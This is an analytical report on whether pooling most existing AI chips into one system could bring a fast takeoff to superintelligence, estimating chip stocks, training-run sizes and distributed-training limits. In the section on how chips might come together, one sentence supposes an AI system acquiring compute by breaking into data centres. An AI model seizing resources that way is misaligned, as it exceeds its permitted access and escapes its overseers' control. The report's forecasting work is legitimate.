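# Could pooling the world's computing power into one AI system trigger a fast takeoff to superintelligence?

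## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field) within days to months. The best-known accounts of how this could happen begin with AI systems that improve their own software. Another account begins with the world's AI chips, which many companies, governments and universities now use for unrelated jobs. According to this account, a single system using most of those chips would become superintelligent through the amount of computation alone.

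The claim is that an AI system of roughly human ability, given most of the AI chips that already exist, would become superintelligent within days to months from the extra computing power alone. "Alone" rules out new algorithms, so the system must use the methods known on the day it gets the chips. It also rules out new chips, such as a better generation of processors released a year later, and years of human research. If engineers needed five years to learn how to use the enlarged machine, their work would account for much of the improvement.

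In a looser version of the claim, the system itself can find new algorithms once it has the chips. Computing power then helps indirectly, by speeding up AI research, whereas in the strict version it directly increases what the system can do. These two effects are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

### Compute and how to count it

*Compute* is the field's informal word for computing resources. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, trace it to the shorthand of the cloud-computing era. People use it both for the capacity of machines and for the total number of calculations that the machines perform. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind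 of scientific notation. (The EU's AI Act, whose definitions stand on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also counts the mere assignment of a value to such a number.)

Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP if they never idled. They would need about 290 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is what *Compute Forecast* assumes in its supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. At the same 40 per cent, a million chips would need about three days, provided they could work together as efficiently as ten thousand do. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January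 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

AI developers use compute for three purposes. Training compute is used to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that help researchers find better methods. Outsiders tend to underestimate how much compute these experiments use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

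Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and *effective compute* is the measure that takes this into account. In a report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote it as a product:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If the software doubles in quality, each FLOP does the work of two. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate annual growth at 1.5 times for hardware per dollar, 2.5 times for spending and 3 times for algorithms. They round the product, about 11, down to 10 and warn that each figure is uncertain. A decade of rapid AI progress cannot settle the claim, because all three factors grew together in that decade, whereas pooling would increase only the amount of hardware devoted to one system and leave hardware per dollar and algorithms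 unchanged.

### Takeoff and superintelligence

Counting a takeoff of days to months as "fast" is generous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made these terms standard, reserved "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, lists his other categories as moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records the objection that the definitions shouldn't use elapsed time at all, because what matters is how much work it takes to make the systems safe. Elapsed time is easier to measure, though, and is adequate for judging a claim about speed.

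Published takeoff estimates often cover a different transition from the one at issue here. Open Philanthropy measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and its model gave a median of about three years. The model's author guessed that the later step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of 1.5 years between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two estimates both depend on AI doing AI research, so neither supports the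 strict claim, however short the interval.

The definition of superintelligence needs as much care as the definition of a fast takeoff. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. They also allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Under this definition, pooled chips might produce a superintelligence without making any single copy more intelligent, which would not be possible if only the individual model counted.

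The claim also depends on the starting point. The same authors note that current models already surpass humans in many respects but are not general enough to qualify as AGI. Anyone who applies the claim to the systems of 2026 is therefore claiming more, since the extra chips would first have to supply whatever generality those systems still lack.

### Four ways to spend the chips

Suppose pooling gives one developer a hundred times as many chips as it had before. The developer can use them for one larger training run, more copies of an existing model, longer thinking on each problem, or more research experiments.

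A larger training run produces a new model. The relevant evidence is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute, and the record of how much earlier large increases in compute improved models. Open Philanthropy's framework shows how a larger run could lead to a very fast takeoff. Its best guess is that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as 20 per cent automation does, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If the largest run used one per cent of the world's chips, using all of them for the same length of time would provide 100 times as much compute. That would be enough if the true gap is tenfold, but on the best guess it would cover only half the gap, counted in powers of ten. The framework has no separate term for data, which is a weakness here. Genewein and colleagues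 point out that efficient training requires data to grow along with the model, and they cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

Running more copies of a model requires no training, so it could begin almost at once, but it doesn't make the individual model more capable. The gain depends on how much better a large group of AI agents performs than a small one, which varies with the kind of work because only some problems can be split into parallel parts. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. But they treat it as an open question whether copies of the same model gain from working together as a group of diverse human specialists does.

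Longer thinking, which researchers call test-time scaling, uses the extra inference compute to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning for a single problem, or make many attempts at it and pick the best. The evidence here consists of curves that plot success against compute per problem. With a hundred times the chips, a model can make a hundred times as many attempts in the same time, but it can't complete a single chain of reasoning a hundred times faster, because each step depends on the one before it.

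Unlike the other uses of compute, experiments contribute only through new algorithms, so they bear only on the looser version of the claim. How much extra compute for experiments would help depends on whether AI research is short of compute or short of ideas. AI 2027 projects that the leading company will give 35 per cent of its compute to research experiments and a further 5 to 10 per cent to running the AIs that do the research.

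A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, but a developer can do them in sequence, first training a better model and then running many copies of it on the same machines, so the gains multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies growth of 10 times a year in effective training compute by 2.5 times a year in inference compute to get growth of 25 times a year in AI's total capacity for intellectual work. This assumes that better models and more copies each raise capacity by their full factor, which the evidence on each use has to establish.

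### A sudden jump and fast growth

Progress can be very fast without a break in its trend, and such a break can still leave AI far short of superintelligence. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a break, or discontinuity, by how many years early a development arrived, given the earlier rate of progress. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken a century at the old rate but took five years, so the device is 95 years early. The group calls ten to a hundred years' worth of progress at once a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one.

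A technology can improve very quickly without any discontinuity. If it doubles every month from 100 units in January, it reaches 200 in February, 400 in March, and more than 100,000 by November, a thousandfold gain in ten months. The discontinuity is zero because each reading is what an observer would have expected from the previous ones.

AI Impacts found at least one large and clear discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it examined. Its researchers had looked for promising cases, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. The example closest to pooling is the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship enormously larger than those before it. It came about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Whether an event looks like a sharp break therefore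 depends heavily on the curve one draws through the earlier points, and people disagree about that curve for AI.

Pooling would suddenly increase the compute available to one system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a sudden hundredfold increase would put the largest run about 3.3 years ahead of schedule. The run would have to grow about a millionfold to be ten years ahead, which is the AI Impacts threshold for even a moderate discontinuity. A much larger jump in ability is possible only if ability responds unevenly to compute, with a threshold or critical mass at some point.

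### How the chips might come together

Market consolidation is the route already under way. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In a national project, a government would buy, rent or requisition the chips within its reach for a single programme. In an international consortium, several states would contribute machines to a system they controlled jointly. An AI system might also acquire computing power itself, by breaking into data centres or paying for access, since more resources are useful for almost any goal it could have.

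Owning computing power does not by itself pool it, since the big owners rent out much of what they hold. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Consolidation also takes years, during which algorithms and chips keep improving, so a superintelligence at the end of it would be little evidence of what compute alone can do. A requisition or seizure could in principle happen fast enough to isolate the effect of compute.

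### What would count as evidence

Nobody has pooled the world's computing power into one AI system, so the evidence has to come from smaller increases in compute. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a large increase in compute, with the algorithms held fixed, that within months produces much more ability than the earlier trend predicts, across nearly all fields instead of a few in which a computer can check the answers. Evidence of a threshold that today's systems have nearly reached would also support the claim.

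Gains that stay on the trend or shrink as compute grows would count against the claim. A pool with a hundred times the compute would then produce roughly the same gains as three years of ordinary growth in hardware and spending, but without the better algorithms those years would also have brought. Gains that appear only after researchers have changed the method would also count against the claim.

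Some closely watched indicators would not settle the claim either way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either event would make the looser version of the claim more plausible, but judging the strict version would still require asking how much of the gain would have appeared without any change in the algorithms.

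## How much computing power there is to pool

How much pooling could increase the leading developer's computing power depends on how many chips exist and how many that developer already uses. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were in operation. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. If it had acquired every working AI chip in the world, its computing power would have grown about seven- to ninefold.

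### Counting the chips

Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial data. For Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60 per cent of the total, it starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It divides that revenue among the chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each portion by an estimated price, which for an H100 in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000. For comparison, Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and the slightly newer H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and about 2.5 million.

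The figures for other makers are less certain. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it buys, so Epoch AI infers the number from the earnings statements of Broadcom, which supplies them. Amazon has disclosed some volumes, while the figures for Huawei rely on analysts' estimates alone. For most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom.

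Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by comparing chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that stores each number in eight binary digits. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. But a chip's practical value depends on the job as well as its peak speed on paper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold, because the newest chips also have more and faster memory. A count in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how quickly the capacity to run AI has grown. It is a better guide to training, where the number of operations is what matters.

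The estimate that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips sold are in operation depends on how long installation takes. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million. A delay of two quarters would give about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. This supports the higher figure, although Nvidia may record a sale well before the chips reach a data centre.

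Other published totals for about the same date are a little lower. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, puts the stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. This is weak confirmation, since the AI Index gives the same growth rate and Nvidia share as Epoch AI and may well be using its data. Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, which provides a better check on the sales estimates. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, leaving the other 56 per cent without such a check.

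The stock has grown a good deal since the end of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language article on Epoch AI's November figures, reports that the total for all chips sold grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier inventory implies that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the middle of 2025. Multiplying the two figures gives about 31 million by the middle of 2026, though this is not a published count. Sales have remained high, with Broadcom alone shipping TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

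But growth has slowed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold that year, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July 2026.

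*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, extends the nine-month doubling from 20 million chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million appears to be the count for the end of 2025. Doubling at the same rate from 31 million in mid-2026 would give about 300 million by then, if factories and investors could sustain that pace.

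### Who uses them

Chip sales show how much computing power there is to pool, but not how much each developer has. Epoch AI estimates each developer's share mainly from the electrical capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert that capacity into numbers of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, then divides the power by what each type draws. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but provides as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

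The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion comes to 1.64 million. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the figure is about right.

Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the former xAI. DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI. Together with OpenAI's, these medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the stock in operation if the total was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million.

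Some of the remaining chips run the models of smaller developers, including models that anyone can download. Others choose the posts and advertisements on social networks, generate images and video, or do scientific work. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Anyone who pooled the world's chips would have to take nearly all of them away from uses that earn money.

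Some of the computing power would also have to come from China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two analysts reached this figure separately, one by counting the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and the other by working out how much computing power its AI models need. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. A pool built by the American government would lack whatever part of this computing power the government couldn't obtain.

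### The largest training run the pool could support

The stock of 16 million H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, has a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would use about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP, though no published source gives this figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the pooled run would be about 110 times as large.

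Much of that 110-fold increase would be possible without pooling. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in the same 100 days, which is 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Adding everyone else's chips would multiply that by about nine.

The factor of 12 exists because developers don't use all their chips for one training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. In 2024, final training runs were only a small part of its research spending. To gain the full factor of 12, OpenAI would have to shut down its products and stop its experiments for more than three months.

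Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 12 equals about 1.5 years of growth and a factor of nine about 1.4 years, or 2.9 years together. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, gives a total of 2.6 to 3.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of hardware.

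| Chips used for 100 days | H100-equivalents | Training run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6.0 × 10^27 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 2.1 × 10^28 | 42 | 2.3 |
| World in operation, low estimate, end of 2025 | 12 million | 4.1 × 10^28 | 83 | 2.7 |
| World in operation, high estimate, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5.5 × 10^28 | 110 | 2.9 |
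| World total sold, mid-2026 | 31 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 210 | 3.3 |

Large errors in the count make little difference when expressed as years of growth. The stock in the last row is more than two and a half times that in the third, but growth closes that gap in only about seven months. The same is true of errors in the assumed speed. The 10^15 figure is roughly what an H100 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip is rated at almost twice that in 8-bit. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit would double the computation in every training run in the table and gain about five months.

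The choice of leading developer matters more for the split between 12 and nine. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, although DeepMind used less than half of that. If Google put all its compute into one training run, the run would use 28 times as much compute as Grok 4's, and pooling the rest of the world's chips would multiply that by only four.

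Grok 4, released in July 2025, is also a dated comparison. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for 2026 models whose developers keep the details private, and Epoch AI's data on such models is already thin after early 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the chips sold by that time could support a run about 40 times as large, rather than 210 times. A developer that pooled the world's chips in 2026 would therefore probably have gained closer to two years of growth in training compute than three over its best existing model.

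All of these figures depend on the assumption that millions of scattered chips can work on one run as efficiently as a single cluster. They measure only the size of the run, not how much more capable the resulting model would be.

### Phones, home computers and older chips

Epoch AI's inventory covers specialised AI chips but not gaming cards, home computers or phones. A rough upper estimate for these devices has to use assumed round numbers. If there were 5 billion phones that each managed 10^12 FLOP per second, a billion home computers at twice that speed, and 200 million gaming cards at 2 × 10^13, their combined peak would be about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per second, equal to 11 million H100s at the speed used above.

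Adding all of that to the 16 million would enlarge the pool by about 70 per cent, equivalent to four months of growth in training compute. If there were twice as many devices, or they were twice as fast, the addition would be equivalent to about six months of growth. The usable amount would be far smaller, because phones run on batteries, owners switch their computers off, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

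Older AI chips add even less. The quarterly sales table in Epoch AI's *ai chip production* lists about a million sales in 2022 and 2023 of Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, and its Chinese variant, the A800. Each chip is less than a third as fast as an H100, so together they come to 0.32 million H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the stock in operation, and the inventory already includes them. Epoch AI doesn't track sales before 2022, but since the stock has roughly tripled every year, chips from before then that are still in use would hardly change the total.

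### An American national project

A government is the most obvious candidate for assembling a pool quickly. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it merged the private sector's AI resources into one programme and spent on the scale of its largest past projects. That would be about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote, in July 2025, and about 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

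They base their budget on the Apollo programme, which at its peak took about 0.8 per cent of US economic output, a share that would be $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project took about half that share. They assume three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 per cent going to hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

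They made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. This gave a stock of 27 million H100-equivalents and, they calculated, a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The FLOP figure looks high. At the H100's 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, 27 million chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the headline estimate.

Berg and Ho's weakest assumption is that a chip achieving 40 per cent of its peak speed draws only 40 per cent of its full power. In practice, a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity. They multiply the chips' power by the 40 per cent utilisation rate and calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They note that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.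 At full power, the chips would need 18.5 gigawatts, more than double that planned capacity.

Data since then also suggest a higher figure. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 gigawatts per million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that rate, 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts, though newer chips are more efficient. Supplying that much power would be an obstacle mainly to a project that put all its chips in one place, because chips that are already running have electricity where they are.

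Most of the 500-fold increase comes from two and a half years of buying new and better chips, which the strict version of the claim rules out. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four to five and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. That multiple is about half the factor of nine calculated above, partly because an American project would leave out chips in the rest of the world.

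The stock of chips has grown faster than they expected. They forecast that the United States would have 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, but the world had bought more than that by mid-2026. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share stayed the same, the companies would have held about 22 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and, at the recent growth rate, would have passed 27 million that autumn, more than a year earlier than forecast.

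Epoch AI expects the world's investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho treated as an exceptional national effort. A government that wanted a very large amount of AI hardware in 2026 would therefore get most of it by taking over what companies had already built, and comparatively little by buying more.

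### The shrinking share left to pool

The leading developers hold a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. The larger a developer's share already is, the less it could gain by adding the rest.

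Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this could happen. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Merging and acquiring every other chip would multiply their compute by five at the start, but increase it by only about a quarter at the end.

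OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans fit this pattern. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, and outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by December 2026. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built for its own models and that holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms have arranged to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, over ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

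Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, so the later part of it may be slow and expensive for the leaders to obtain. Once they have most of the world's chips, their computing power can't grow faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require world spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

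Pooling everyone else's chips with its own would have multiplied OpenAI's compute about ninefold at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute continued to quadruple each year while the world's tripled, the gain would fall to about sevenfold at the end of 2026 and fourfold at the end of 2028. At the recent growth rate, the compute used in training runs increases fourfold in about ten months. If that rate had by then slowed to the threefold annual growth of the world's stock, the same increase would take about 15 months.

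## Whether pooled machines could work as one

The world's working AI chips could perform about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, but a single training run could use all of that only if the chips exchanged results fast enough to avoid waiting for data. Over ordinary internet connections, standard training methods would leave them idle almost all the time. Dedicated cables or less frequent exchanges could recover much of the lost capacity, but nobody has tried either at anything near this scale.

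### Dividing one training run among many chips

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large grids of numbers, the model's parameters. In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the layers and measure how far the model's predictions were from the actual text. They then work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error, and update the parameters. Because each step starts with the parameters from the step before, extra chips can help only by sharing the work within a step.

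In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups work separately until the end of each training step, when they combine their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. A gradient contains one number for each parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each group must receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, or about two trillion numbers for a model with a trillion parameters.

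Tensor parallelism divides a single multiplication among several chips. The chips must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, which in a large model means hundreds of exchanges per step. Developers therefore use this method only between chips with very fast connections, usually in the same server.

Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. This sends much less data between chips, but those at the end of the line have nothing to do at first. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the layers. With 8 groups of chips and 32 pieces, a simple schedule leaves each group idle about 18 per cent of the time. Newer schedules can remove the idle time but need more memory.

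Large training runs combine these methods because each one creates more traffic the more developers rely on it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each multiplication 8 ways, across 4,096 chips. A worldwide pool would have thousands of times as many chips.

### Limits that more chips don't remove

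A developer can always occupy more chips by putting more text into each batch. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but once the gradient is accurate enough, further text adds little. The *critical batch size* is roughly where the returns start to shrink. In a formula from 2018 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the reduction in error from one step is

reduction = largest possible reduction ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

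At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half of the largest possible reduction in loss. A batch ten times as big achieves 91 per cent of it, so ten times as many chips produce only 1.8 times as much progress per step.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives however much data the link can carry, sets a minimum time for each training step. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers, and each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication and the data exchange after it take at least 9 millionths of a second, so a step takes at least 4.3 thousandths of a second and three months allows about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per step, the model could process about 7 × 10^15 tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters,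 using about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, but the limit is more than 300 times the size of the pooled run.

Efficiency falls well before that point. Larger models generally need more training steps, so each step must be shorter if the run is to take the same time. To shorten the steps, engineers have to split the multiplications into smaller pieces across more chips. Halving the sides of two square grids of numbers cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data only to a quarter. The chips therefore spend more time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

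Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and searched for the best way to divide each one among the chips. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, efficiency fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once the run reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, this happened at about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. The pooled run falls between the two limits. If it trained a dense model, the pool would have almost three times as many chips as it could use efficiently. Beyond the limit, they expect efficiency to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so the pool would lose less than a third of its output.

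A shorter run would be much less efficient. In the paper's simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so cutting three months to nine days lowers the limit a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than xAI used for Grok 4. Even at full efficiency, the pool could supply only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in nine days, slightly less than OpenAI's own chips could perform in 100 days. If a takeoff had to happen within days, a pooled training run would therefore add little to what the leading developer could achieve alone in a few months.

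The estimate of 2 × 10^28 FLOP depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. It assumes slow growth, in proportion to the sixth root of training compute. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024), published just before the estimate, tested models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, growing nearly in proportion to the square root of that amount. When Epoch AI put this faster growth into the simulation, efficiency began to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 50 times the size of the pooled run.

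*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) has since applied the square-root pattern, with a slightly different constant and a 20 per cent safety margin, to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. A pooled run might need 2,000 trillion tokens, over ten thousand times as many. At that scale, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 280 million tokens, while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates a figure of 1.1 billion from later work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025). The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. The newer results suggest that the 2024 limit is too low, but they rely on very long extrapolations.

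### Training across distant sites

The simulated limits assume all the chips are in one cluster with fast internal connections. Between distant sites, developers would use data parallelism, which needs only one exchange of data per training step. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

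The time an exchange takes depends mostly on the link. The update for a model with a trillion parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits at 16 bits per parameter. If the sites are connected in a ring that carries traffic both ways, each link has to carry about that much in each direction. This would take 27 minutes over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second. Over a link that matches the 200 terabits per second of the transatlantic cable MAREA, it would take 0.08 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel 4,800 km. If each training step takes five seconds to compute, the exchange would add 2 per cent to the training time over the large cable, while sites with the business connection would wait 27 minutes after every step.

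In October 2025, Epoch AI examined a much larger training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly the size of the pooled run, spread over 23 American sites along 4,800 km of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so each link would need 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA to finish an exchange in 0.22 seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

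That conclusion relies on the larger estimate of the critical batch size, which allows nearly five seconds per step. With batches of 280 million tokens, each step could take only about 1.2 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would add almost a fifth to the training time unless the chips kept computing during it. Laying the cables is a more serious obstacle to a fast takeoff. They are cheap compared with the chips, but they need permits and have to be laid along thousands of kilometres of highway, so a pool that governments or companies assembled in a hurry would have to start with existing links.

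### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also train over slow links by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site takes many training steps on its own data before exchanging updates with the others. The sites average the changes each has made to the model since the last exchange, apply the average to a shared copy, and continue training from that copy. In the original experiments, sites took up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

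If the sites on the business connection ran 500 five-second steps between exchanges, they would compute for 42 minutes, and each exchange would take 27 minutes. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 would shorten the exchange to about 7 minutes, and later versions of the method can send one part of the model while training continues. With these changes, a link far too slow for ordinary data parallelism would cause little delay.

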